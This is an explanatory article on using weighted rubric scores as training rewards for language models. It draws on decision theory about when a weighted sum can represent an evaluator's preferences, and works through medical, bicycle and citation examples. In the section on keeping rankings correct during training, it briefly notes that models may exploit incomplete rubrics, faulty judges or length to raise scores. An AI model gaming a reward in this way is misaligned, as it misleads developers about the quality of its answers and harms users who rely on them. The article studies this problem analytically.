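# Validity of weighted rubric scores as a training target for language models

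## How a weighted rubric becomes a training reward

A weighted rubric is a list of requirements for a good response, each with a number that marks its importance. Teachers have long graded essays with such lists, and since about 2025 developers have also used them to train large language models. A second model checks each response against the list, a program adds up the numbers for the requirements that the response meets, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The method assumes that the total reflects what the rubric's creators value. Decision analysts, who study choices with several goals at once, had already spent decades working out when a weighted total can do that.

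Each requirement in a rubric is a *criterion*, and the number beside it is its *weight*. The language model that decides whether a response meets a criterion is the *judge*, which some papers call a verifier. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric broadly enough to include several levels of performance on each dimension. Many training rubrics allow only a yes or no on each criterion, which makes the verdicts easy to add up but coarse.

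In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. This works most easily where a program can check the attempt, such as a maths problem with a known solution or code that has to pass tests. Much of what people ask of language models can't be checked this way. The usual remedy was to have annotators compare many pairs of responses, then train a reward model to predict their preferences as a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that these reward models rely on surface features such as length and formatting, and need a great many comparisons. A rubric instead breaks the judgement into pieces that a judge can check one at a time and a person can read. However, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, training then depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

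### A rubric for a bicarbonate dose

One of the medical rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues publish is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the excess acid, here 40 mEq per litre) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq for a full correction. According to the reference answer, correcting that fast is risky, and he should receive about 150 mEq.

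Six criteria carry positive weights. The table lists them in shortened form and applies them to two invented answers. The "no-dose answer" does everything well except state the safe dose. The "bare answer" gives only the formula and the safe dose.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | No-dose answer | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | Essential | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 5 | 0 | 5 |
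| Explains why a partial correction comes first | Important | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Important | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 22 | 17 | 10 |

To turn the verdicts into a reward, a program computes a normalised weighted sum:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

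Here k is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. When the weights are positive, dividing by their total keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so prompts with long and short rubrics share a scale. The no-dose answer scores 17/22, or 0.77, and the bare answer scores 10/22, or 0.45.

Those two numbers should concern anyone treating the patient, because the answer that scores 0.77 does not give the dose the question asked for. The only amount of bicarbonate it mentions may well be the 780 mEq for full correction, which is more than five times what the reference answer recommends.

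The formula has variants. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) presents it as the common form in existing work but divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, so that criteria with negative weights act as penalties. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training agents that write research reports, replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score from 0 to 4, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Both variants still multiply each verdict by its weight and add the results.

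The main alternative is a *holistic score*. The judge reads the response together with the whole rubric, including its labels, and directly returns one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. A judge giving a holistic score can rate a dosing answer without a dose 3 out of 10 however good the rest is, but it may not, and the rating doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

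### From score to update

A training algorithm uses the rewards to change the model. In this field it is often GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which eight of the nineteen methods tabulated by Shan and Shao use. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ; Gunjal and colleagues drew 16. The judge then scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get that response's *advantage*. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become slightly more probable and those with a negative advantage slightly less so. The cycle repeats with new prompts; Gunjal and colleagues ran it for 300 steps.

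Suppose the model writes four answers to the bicarbonate question. One is the no-dose answer (17 points of 22), two are bare answers (10 points each), and one only explains partial correction and uses the patient's data (7 points). The average is 11 points, or a score of 0.50. The no-dose answer therefore has an advantage of +0.27, each bare answer has −0.05, and the last has −0.18. The update moves the model towards the no-dose answer and slightly away from the two bare answers, which do state the dose.

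As the example shows, the effect of a reward in GRPO depends on the rest of the group. A response that earns 0.77 is reinforced if the others scored lower on average and suppressed if they scored higher. Larger gaps produce larger advantages and so stronger updates. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, use the plain subtraction described here and discard any group whose responses all earn the same reward, because every advantage in such a group is zero. They omit the original GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

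### Rubrics as Rewards

Researchers were already using instance-specific rubrics, each written for one prompt, to evaluate models when Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI turned them into training rewards. They assembled about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. Hiring experts to write 40,000 rubrics would have been expensive, so they used GPT-4o to write the medical rubrics and o3-mini to write the science ones. They gave the model each question with a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's knowledge, and told it to write 7 to 20 self-contained criteria. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

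Each criterion received one of four labels. Essential covers critical facts and safety checks, Important covers key reasoning and completeness, and Optional covers style and extra depth. Pitfall marks a common mistake or omission. The writing model also gave each criterion a number, which is where the 5s, 4s and 3s of the bicarbonate rubric come from. For the weighted sum used in training, however, Gunjal and colleagues set those numbers aside and assigned one weight by hand to each label:

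| Label | Weight in training |
|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 |
| Important | 0.7 |
| Optional | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | 0.9 |

They phrased pitfalls positively for this purpose, so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. The switch happens to change nothing on the six positive criteria of the bicarbonate rubric, where the two answers still score 0.77 and 0.45. The writing model gave the seventh criterion, a pitfall about failing to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection, a weight of −1, which is a fifth the size of an Essential criterion's weight. The label scheme raises that to nine tenths. With the pitfall included, the no-dose answer, which explains the risk, rises to 0.81 and the bare answer falls to 0.38.

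The instructions to the writing model define an Essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response "invalid". By that definition, the no-dose answer is invalid, while the bare answer, though thin, is not. The weighted sum cannot represent invalidity. It deducts 5 of 22 points for a missed Essential criterion, and meeting three Important criteria is enough to offset twice that loss.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared the rubric rewards with a baseline in which the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric variant, the holistic score, improved on that baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Training on the weighted sum also beat the untrained model and its instruction-tuned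 version. However, they describe fixed weights as potentially brittle and hard to tune, though easier to interpret, and removing the weight labels did no harm in a separate test. A single generic rubric applied to every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

A smaller experiment helps separate the rubric's contribution to the gain from other causes. It used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and the holistic score as the rubric reward.

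| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric recovers about two thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. A rubric generated without a reference answer does about as well. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the judge something specific to check against, and a rubric is one good way to do that. Rubrics also help weak judges. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored 26.7% under the holistic rubric reward and 22.0% under the plain rating.

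The HealthBench figures should be discounted somewhat. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so if the model learned to satisfy that judge's quirks, this would also raise its evaluation score. HealthBench is also a weighted rubric, and it is not very surprising that training on one set of rubrics raises scores on another. The gain on GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems but is smaller.

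### HealthBench and its point scheme

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to evaluate how models handle conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should not. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points for all criteria that apply, divided by the highest possible total.

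*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how physicians can use such a scale. A clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint and his blood pressure is dropping. The rubric gives 10 points for an instruction to call for help within the first sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it subtracts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The model's response mentions fluids but never says to call anyone, so it scores 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. If it had opened with the call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. The difference is 20 points because the physicians wrote the same failure into the rubric twice, as a missed reward and as a penalty.

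Implementations differ in how they handle a negative score. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each conversation's negative score to zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official procedure lets a conversation keep a negative score and clips only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1. The difference would matter a good deal in training, because the algorithm cannot distinguish a useless answer from a dangerous one if both score zero.

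Even with penalties this large, a response can make up for a missed criterion by meeting others. Zheng and colleagues call HealthBench's scoring "compensatory" for this reason and note that it sets no minimum a response must reach. Whether such compensation is acceptable depends on what the evaluator cares about. Clearer prose can reasonably make up for a missing note on lifestyle, but probably not for failing to tell the user to call for help.

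### How widely laboratories train on rubrics

By late 2026, rubric rewards were used well beyond research prototypes. Mehta and Chen call reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards "now a standard stage of post-training", the phase that follows a model's initial training on text. They work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written tasks and rubrics, so they have an interest in that being true. They did use rubric rewards at scale, though, when they trained Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super separately on five of Surge AI's datasets, three of which based the reward on rubrics.

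In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that it dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. It trains on rubric-guided data instead, and the model being trained also serves as the judge. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trains a model to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent's actions. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the reward is based on the plain average, which is equivalent to a weighted sum with equal weights. The team mixes this with a rule-based check in a ratio of nine to one to guard against responses that exploit the judge.

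It is harder to say how many laboratories use a weighted sum in particular. DeepSeek's description would fit a holistic score at least as well. *GLM-5* (2026) lists generative reward models, which are language models acting as judges, among three kinds of reward signal, but such a judge need not use a rubric. In their table of nineteen methods, Shan and Shao describe only two as using a weighted sum, though others use variants of it, such as weights adjusted for correlation between criteria. Developers also use weighted sums to combine a rubric score with other rewards, so a team that avoids weights inside its rubric may still have to choose them at this stage. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the rubric score makes up 50% of the final reward, format and citations 20% each, and the use of search 10%.

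### Two demands on the score

A rubric score is valid as a training target if it ranks responses as the evaluator would and continues to do so as a model is trained to raise it.

The bicarbonate rubric scores the no-dose answer above the bare answer, which may be the wrong order. If the physician who stands behind the rubric prefers the bare answer, the fault would lie in the weights or in the decision to add them up. A more accurate judge would not help, because every verdict in the table is already correct. If the physician prefers the no-dose answer, perhaps because a colleague can look up a dose but needs the reasoning, then the score is right and the label Essential is wrong. The rubric's numbers don't show which answer the physician prefers, so someone has to ask.

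Keeping the ordering correct through training is harder, because training changes the responses that the score has to rank. A rubric may rank a model's current answers correctly but misrank the answers the model gives after several hundred updates, each favouring whatever raised the total score. *RubricCraft* (2026) states that once a rubric becomes a reward, its defects become the model's target. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that models may exploit incomplete rubrics or faulty verdicts, so a higher rubric score need not mean a better response.

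A longer answer has more chances to meet some criterion, so length alone can raise the score. HealthBench Professional, a later version of HealthBench, corrects for this by deducting a small amount for every character beyond 2,000. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to a medical model whose answers average roughly 4,100 characters on the hard subset of the original HealthBench and 4,400 on the Professional version. The deductions come to about 16 and 7 points out of 100, respectively. Training on the uncorrected score would therefore reward the model for length as well as for medical content.

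## When a weighted sum can represent what an evaluator values

Giving the dose criterion more weight would correct the ranking of the two bicarbonate answers. The other five positive criteria total 17 points, so if the dose criterion were worth 18 points instead of 5, every answer with the safe dose would outscore every answer without it. But the scores would still misrepresent the views of a physician who considers all answers without the safe dose equally useless, because those answers' totals would range from 0 to 17 points out of 35. No set of positive weights removes that spread, and some evaluators rank answers in an order that no weights can reproduce.

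Decision analysts have worked out which preferences a weighted sum can represent. The conditions are stricter if the sum must show how much better one response is than another as well as rank them correctly. Training on an average reward depends on the size of these differences.

### Value functions

A *value function* gives every possible response a number, with higher numbers for responses the evaluator prefers and equal numbers for responses between which the evaluator is indifferent. Under a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, responses differ only in which criteria they meet. Six criteria allow 64 combinations, and an evaluator could in principle rank all 64 and give higher numbers to those ranked higher.

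An additive value function replaces the 64 numbers with six. In slightly different notation, Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, write it as

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁v₁(x₁) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here n is the number of criteria (decision analysts call them attributes), and xᵢ is the response's level on criterion i. The function vᵢ converts that level into a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If every criterion has only two levels, each vᵢ(xᵢ) is the judge's verdict, and the formula is the normalised rubric reward. Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, calls this yes-or-no case a "take it or leave it" function, because each item adds a fixed amount only if it is present.

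Anyone can compute such a total. It is a value function only if some set of weights makes it agree with the evaluator's preferences.

### Preferential independence

If two responses both meet a criterion, or both miss it, that criterion adds the same amount to each total and cannot affect which is larger. A weighted sum can therefore represent an evaluator's preferences only if the evaluator's choice between two responses does not depend on the criteria that both meet or both miss.

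A set of criteria is *preferentially independent* of the rest if the evaluator's preferences among responses that differ only on that set don't depend on the scores those responses share on the remaining criteria. The criteria are *mutually preferentially independent* if this holds for every set of them, including each criterion on its own.

Even one criterion can prevent a weighted sum from representing an evaluator's preferences. v. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, give the example of a car buyer who prefers a larger car to a smaller one if both have power steering, but the smaller one if neither does, because a large car without it is hard to handle. No single weight for size can represent this buyer's preferences, because it would have to be positive for cars with power steering and negative for cars without it.

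Failures that involve two criteria at once are harder to notice. v. Winterfeldt and Fischer illustrate this with their own preferences among places to live. The options differ in the home (a farm or a city apartment), the drive to work (20 minutes or an hour) and whether a high-speed transit line is nearby. Other things equal, they always prefer the farm, the shorter drive and the transit line. With the transit line, they would choose the farm with the long drive over the apartment with the short one, because the long drive hardly matters when there is an alternative. Without the line, they would choose the apartment. In a weighted sum, the line adds the same amount to both homes, so it can't reverse the choice between them.

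Rubric authors can miss this problem because the natural check on a criterion is whether meeting it always makes a response better. All three attributes in the housing example pass that check. Authors would find the problem only by checking whether the trade-off between two of the attributes depends on the third.

### The additive representation theorem

Preferential independence is clearly necessary for a weighted sum. The surprising result is that, under some further conditions, it is also sufficient. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves a general version of the theorem. It has four conditions:

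- At least three criteria make a difference to the evaluator.
- Each criterion varies over a range without gaps, such as all the numbers from 0 to 100.
- The evaluator can compare any two responses, and the comparisons are transitive: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- The preferences are continuous, which means that a small enough change to a response never reverses a strict preference.

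Given these conditions, a continuous additive value function exists if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. To check independence, it is enough to vary the shared criteria one at a time, since any larger change is a series of single ones. Two additive functions that fit the same preferences can differ only in their zero point and unit size, so with finely graded criteria the ranking of responses determines the relative weights.

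The economist Gerard Debreu proved the classic version in 1960. Luce and Tukey in 1964, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky in 1971, developed an algebraic approach that replaces continuity with two other conditions. The first is *solvability*: if a response is better than some benchmark when one criterion is at a high level, and worse when that criterion is at a low level, then some level in between must make the response exactly as good as the benchmark. The second, the *Archimedean* condition, rules out infinitely large differences in importance. Wakker shows that the algebraic approach is more general than Debreu's.

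With only two criteria, independence is too weak. It ensures that more accuracy is better at any level of clarity, and more clarity at any level of accuracy, but no third criterion is left to vary while those two trade off. The theorem then needs an extra condition, named after the mathematician G. Thomsen, whose result about three families of parallel lines in a plane underlies the proof that Debreu gives in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, online 2013). Suppose that an evaluator scores accuracy and clarity from 0 to 10 and is indifferent within each of these pairs:

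- accuracy 3 with clarity 6, and accuracy 5 with clarity 4
- accuracy 5 with clarity 8, and accuracy 7 with clarity 6

The *Thomsen condition* requires the evaluator also to be indifferent between accuracy 3 with clarity 8 and accuracy 7 with clarity 4. A sum needs this because if we write the first two indifferences as equations and add them, the terms for accuracy 5 and clarity 6 cancel, which leaves the third indifference.

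### Criteria that are simply met or unmet

Most training rubrics don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. A yes-or-no criterion has no level between met and unmet at which to balance one response against another. The classical results can still hold for rubrics that mix yes-or-no criteria with finely graded ones. According to *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, they hold if three components are solvable and independence holds, or if only two are solvable and a stronger cancellation condition holds.

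The theory for purely yes-or-no criteria comes from the study of probability. In 1931 Bruno de Finetti asked whether any reasonable ranking of events by likelihood must match a ranking by numerical probabilities. His main axiom was that if event A is more likely than event B, then "A or C" is more likely than "B or C" for any event C that overlaps with neither. If each elementary event stands for a met criterion, and "more likely" means "better", this axiom is mutual preferential independence and the probabilities are weights.

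Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg answered de Finetti's question in 1959. As Conder and Slinko (2004) recount in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, suitable numbers always exist for up to four elements, but not for five. For rubrics, this means that if an evaluator's preferences are independent and without ties, and every criterion is worth meeting, weights are certain to exist only up to four criteria. The counterexample contains four preferences:

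| Criteria met by the better response | Criteria met by the worse response | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5 | w₁ + w₃ > w₂ + w₄ + w₅ |
| 2, 4 | 1, 5 | w₂ + w₄ > w₁ + w₅ |
| 2, 5 | 3, 4 | w₂ + w₅ > w₃ + w₄ |
| 4, 5 | 2 | w₄ + w₅ > w₂ |

Each preference is reasonable on its own, and none contradicts independence. But no weights can satisfy all four inequalities, because adding them up would make w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ + 2w₄ + 2w₅ greater than itself.

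The departure from a weighted sum can be very slight. Conder and Slinko give a method for building such rankings that works, for instance, with weights of 10, 9, 8, 5 and 4. Under these weights, all four comparisons in the table are ties (18 against 18, 14 against 14, 13 against 13, and 9 against 9). An evaluator could follow the weights everywhere else but break these ties in favour of the response on the left, including when both responses also meet some further criterion. This evaluator's preferences would be independent, but no weights would reproduce them. The original weights fail on only 9 of the 496 possible pairs of patterns, and in those nine they produce a tie rather than the opposite preference.

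Weights exist exactly when no collection of preferences, with repeats allowed, balances out in this way. For five criteria, checking collections of up to four distinct comparisons is enough, and for six criteria, up to five. Peter Fishburn conjectured that this pattern continues, so that six would be enough for seven criteria. Conder and Slinko disproved this by constructing rankings over seven elements that pass every check with up to six comparisons but that no weights can represent. The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues used averaged 7.5 criteria, so such cases can arise in rubrics of ordinary length. In practice, near-ties like these probably do less harm than plain failures of independence.

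Another, more common consequence of yes-or-no criteria is that the ranking no longer determines the weights, even when suitable weights exist. With two criteria, for example, weights of 2 and 1 rank the four possible patterns of yes and no in the same order as weights of 10 and 1. The two sets of weights differ only in how far apart they score the responses.

### Getting the differences right

A value function as defined above represents only the order of the evaluator's preferences. Applying any increasing transformation to its values, such as squaring them when none is negative, gives another value function. Two stronger claims are possible.

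| The total is right about | A judgement it must match | Condition on the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A is better than B | Mutual preferential independence |
| Differences | Going from B to A is a bigger improvement than going from D to C | Difference independence as well |
| Gambles | An even chance of A or D is better than B for certain | Additive independence |

Smith and Dyer illustrate the claim about differences with a doctor who rates five cities where she could work. She gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. If the ratings correctly measure differences in value, moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points). Analysts call ratings of this kind a *measurable* value function. The only changes that preserve such a function are changes to its zero point and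 unit.

A criterion is *difference independent* of the others if meeting it brings the same improvement regardless of whether the others are met. Otherwise the criteria *interact*, meaning that the value of meeting one depends on whether another is met. Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, give conditions under which a sum correctly represents differences in value. In Smith and Dyer's restatement, three conditions are together sufficient: the criteria are mutually preferentially independent, at least one of them is difference independent of the others, and the judgements of difference are consistent with the preference order. Consistency means that if A is better than B, then going from any worse response to A is a bigger improvement than going from that response to B.

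A sum can rank options as an evaluator does but misrepresent the differences in value between them. Smith and Dyer describe a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, q, by the square root of its length in years, l, and by a term for consumption, which we can hold constant. Doubling the quality from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the value from 0.8 to 1.6 if the life lasts four years, and from 2.4 to 4.8 if it lasts 36, so the improvement is three times as large in the longer life. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln q + ½ ln l, which ranks all lives in the same order. In that sum, however, doubling the quality adds 0.69 in both cases.

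Asking this person for ratings in the usual way would not produce the logarithms. If quality ranges from 0.2 to 1 and an analyst asks which level is halfway between, the natural answer is 0.6. To find the halfway point for the additive function, the analyst would have to ask at which level the person would give up as many years to move from 0.2 to that level as to move from that level to 1. Starting from 50 years in each case, the answer is 0.447, and the person would give up 40 years for either step. Few people can answer such a question. An analyst who adds up the natural answers may even get the order wrong. With equal weights, two years at full quality score 0.60 and eighteen years at a quality of 0.5 score 0.49, although this person values the second life about 50% more.

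Smith and Dyer conclude that the standard methods for building an additive value function implicitly assume difference independence. Their article began as an argument over a 134-attribute value model that analysts had built for the US Air Force without mentioning the assumption. A rubric author who gives a criterion five points without considering which other criteria the response meets likewise assumes that it is always worth five points. Converting a scale from 0 to 4 into evenly spaced scores also assumes that each step is worth the same.

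Some economists have doubted that strength of preference means anything. A choice between two cities shows which one the doctor prefers, but no choice shows that one improvement is bigger than another. Smith and Dyer report that the economist Mark Machina said he would answer a question about strength of preference by asking what it meant. One reply is to measure improvements in money, but Smith and Dyer show that the usual shortcuts for doing so still assume difference independence. Asking about gambles is another way to give differences a practical meaning.

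### Gambles and the 50–50 test

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Under standard assumptions about consistent choice, there is a *utility function* whose average, with each outcome's utility weighted by its probability, ranks gambles as the evaluator does. A utility function is therefore a value function that also ranks gambles correctly. Like a measurable value function, it is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

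A weighted sum can be a utility function only if the criteria are *additively independent*. This means that the evaluator's preferences among gambles depend only on the probability of meeting each criterion, not on which criteria tend to be met together. Fishburn developed the condition in the 1960s, and it became a central result in Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives.

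For two criteria, one question tests it. Hold everything else fixed and offer the evaluator two gambles on a fair coin:

- Heads gives a response that meets both criteria, and tails one that meets neither.
- Heads gives a response that meets only the first criterion, and tails one that meets only the second.

In both gambles, each criterion has a 50% chance of being met, so any weighted sum gives them the same average score, (w₁ + w₂)/2. If an evaluator prefers one gamble to the other, no weights can represent their preferences. With a longer rubric, a weighted sum can represent the evaluator's preferences only if they are indifferent between the two gambles for every pair of criteria, however the remaining criteria are set.

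v. Winterfeldt and Fischer apply the test to a prize consisting of a car and some cash. In one gamble the winner gets either a new Porsche with a lot of money or an old Volkswagen with very little. In the other, the Porsche comes with the small sum and the Volkswagen with the large one. They expect most people to choose the second gamble, because it guarantees a fairly good outcome. Here the two goods are partial substitutes.

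Other goods are worth more together. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, describe a person who assigns a utility of 5 to being both healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. An even chance of both or neither has an average utility of 2.5. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average is 2, although the chances of health and of wealth are still 50% each. Shoham points out that changing the 5 to a 3 would make health and wealth additively independent, because health would then always add 2 and wealth always 1.

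Weights of 2 and 1 put the four original states in the right order. They fail only when used to compare distances or take averages. As v. Winterfeldt and Fischer explain, a sum that ranks gambles correctly also ranks risk-free outcomes correctly, but the reverse isn't always true.

### Why training on expected reward needs more than the right order

A language model in training is a gamble in this sense, since it gives each possible response some probability. A developer who trains it to raise the average reward is choosing among gambles, and a reward that ranks individual responses correctly can still give a worse gamble the higher average.

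Suppose users ask how to replace the brake pads on a bicycle. A rubric gives a weight of 2 to listing the steps in the right order and a weight of 1 to naming the pads that fit. Suppose also that the evaluator's utilities are the same as in the health and wealth example, since instructions are much more useful to someone who has the right pads.

| Response | Evaluator's utility | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
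| Right steps and right pads | 5 | 1.00 |
| Right steps only | 2 | 0.67 |
| Right pads only | 1 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.00 |

The reward ranks the four responses correctly, but it adds 0.33 for the pads whether or not the response has the right steps. The evaluator values the pads at 1 without the right steps and 3 with them.

One model always gives the right steps but never the right pads, for an average reward of 0.67 and an average utility of 2. Another model gets everything right half the time and everything wrong the other half, for an average reward of 0.50 and an average utility of 2.5. Training on the rubric reward favours the first model, but the evaluator would prefer the second.

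The error also affects individual updates, which in GRPO depend on how each reward compares with the group's average. Take a group of four responses in which one gets both things right, two get only the steps right, and one gets neither right. The average reward is 0.58, so the two steps-only responses each have an advantage of +0.08 and the update makes them more likely. But their utility to the evaluator is 2, below the group's average of 2.25, so they should become less likely.

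If training could make the model give the best possible response to every prompt every time, the order of the rewards would be enough, because any reward that ranks that response first would work. Real training falls well short of this. A small model may never reliably meet both criteria, and an update that improves answers to one prompt can make answers to another worse. Training then trades some responses against others according to how far apart their rewards are.

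Evaluators often care about avoiding rare disasters as well as about average quality. A utility function can accommodate this by giving a disastrous response a very low number. That number has to reflect how much worse the response is than the others, which can't be determined from a ranking alone.

### Multiplicative and multilinear forms

When additive independence fails, a weaker condition may still keep the formula manageable. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971) introduced one such condition, *utility independence*. A set of criteria is utility independent if the evaluator's preferences among gambles on those criteria stay the same whatever fixed levels the other criteria have. In Bacchus and Grove's example, health and wealth are utility independent of each other, since the person prefers a higher chance of health whether rich or poor.

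Utility independence is stricter than preferential independence, because attitudes to risk can shift even when preferences among sure outcomes don't. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer imagine someone choosing between a sure $15 and a gamble that wins $100 or loses $50. If both options come with a colour television, the person might take the gamble, since having the set would make a loss easier to bear. Without the television, they might prefer the sure $15. They always want the television and more money, but money is not utility independent of the television because their willingness to gamble depends on whether they get it.

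Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, set out the forms that follow. If every set of criteria is utility independent of the rest, the utility function u is either a weighted sum or a product:

1 + K·u = (1 + K·w₁u₁) × (1 + K·w₂u₂) × … × (1 + K·wₙuₙ)

Here uᵢ ranges from 0 to 1, and for a yes-or-no criterion it is the verdict. The weight wᵢ is the utility of a response that meets only criterion i. The constant K is set so that a response that meets every criterion has utility 1. If the weights add up to 1, K is zero and the utility is the ordinary weighted sum. A positive K means the criteria are worth more together than separately, and a negative K means they partly substitute for each other.

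For the brake pads, dividing the utilities by 5 gives weights of 0.4 for the steps and 0.2 for the pads. These add up to only 0.6, and K is 5. For a response that gets both the steps and the pads right, 1 + 5u = (1 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 6, so u is 1. For one that gets only the steps right, 1 + 5u = 3, so u is 0.4, as it should be.

The multiplicative form needs only one more constant than the weighted sum, and the weights determine that constant. But it requires all the criteria to interact in the same direction. It can't represent a rubric in which two safety warnings partly substitute for each other while a diagnosis and a treatment are worth more together. Dyer and Sarin derive a similar choice between a sum and a product for measurable value functions, though *On the Difference Between the Cardinalities of Measurable Value Functions* (1997) shows that their theorem needs an additional technical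 condition.

If each single criterion is utility independent of the rest but larger sets may not be, the result is the *multilinear* form. It has a separate constant for every combination of criteria. For three yes-or-no criteria c₁, c₂ and c₃, it is

u = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₁₂c₁c₂ + w₁₃c₁c₃ + w₂₃c₂c₃ + w₁₂₃c₁c₂c₃

Each product equals 1 only when the response meets all the criteria in it, so w₁₂ is the bonus or penalty for meeting the first two together. A rubric with three criteria needs 7 constants, and one with seven criteria needs 127, which is more than anyone is likely to specify by hand.

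When criteria interact, a model's average score can also rise on every criterion while its responses get worse overall. Ha and Haddawy compare two plans when overall utility is the product of the utilities on two attributes. The first plan always scores 1 on one attribute and 0 on the other, and each attribute is equally likely to get the 1. The second plan does the same half the time, and otherwise scores ⅓ on both. The first plan has the higher average on each attribute, ½ against 5/12, but its overall utility is always zero, while the second plan's averages 1/18. Ha and Haddawy prove that higher averages on every attribute do imply higher average overall utility if utility is additive, or if the attributes vary independently of each other across outcomes.

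As v. Winterfeldt and Fischer note, additive models approximate other models rather well when a higher level on each attribute is always better. This gives some support to using a weighted sum when meeting each criterion in a rubric improves a response regardless of which others it meets. But they were writing about helping a person choose among a few options, where an error matters only if it changes the choice. In training, an error in the differences between scores affects the size of every update. Their result also doesn't apply if meeting a criterion sometimes makes a response worse.

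### A citation that helps a true claim and harms a false one

Consider a rubric for factual questions with two criteria: the main claim is true, and it has a citation. A citation makes a true claim easier to check. It can make a false claim worse, because readers are more inclined to believe it. An evaluator might have these utilities, shown beside the reward when truth has a weight of 1.0 and the citation 0.3, the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave Essential and Optional criteria:

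| Response | Evaluator's utility | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| True, with citation | 10 | 1.00 |
| True, no citation | 7 | 0.77 |
| False, no citation | 2 | 0.00 |
| False, with citation | 0 | 0.23 |

The reward has the last two responses in the wrong order, and changing the weights will not help. The citation's weight must be positive to rank the cited true claim above the uncited one, but negative to rank the uncited false claim above the cited one, and a weight of zero ties both pairs. This case has the same structure as the example of the large car without power steering, and it violates the weakest condition in the theory, preferential independence for a single criterion.

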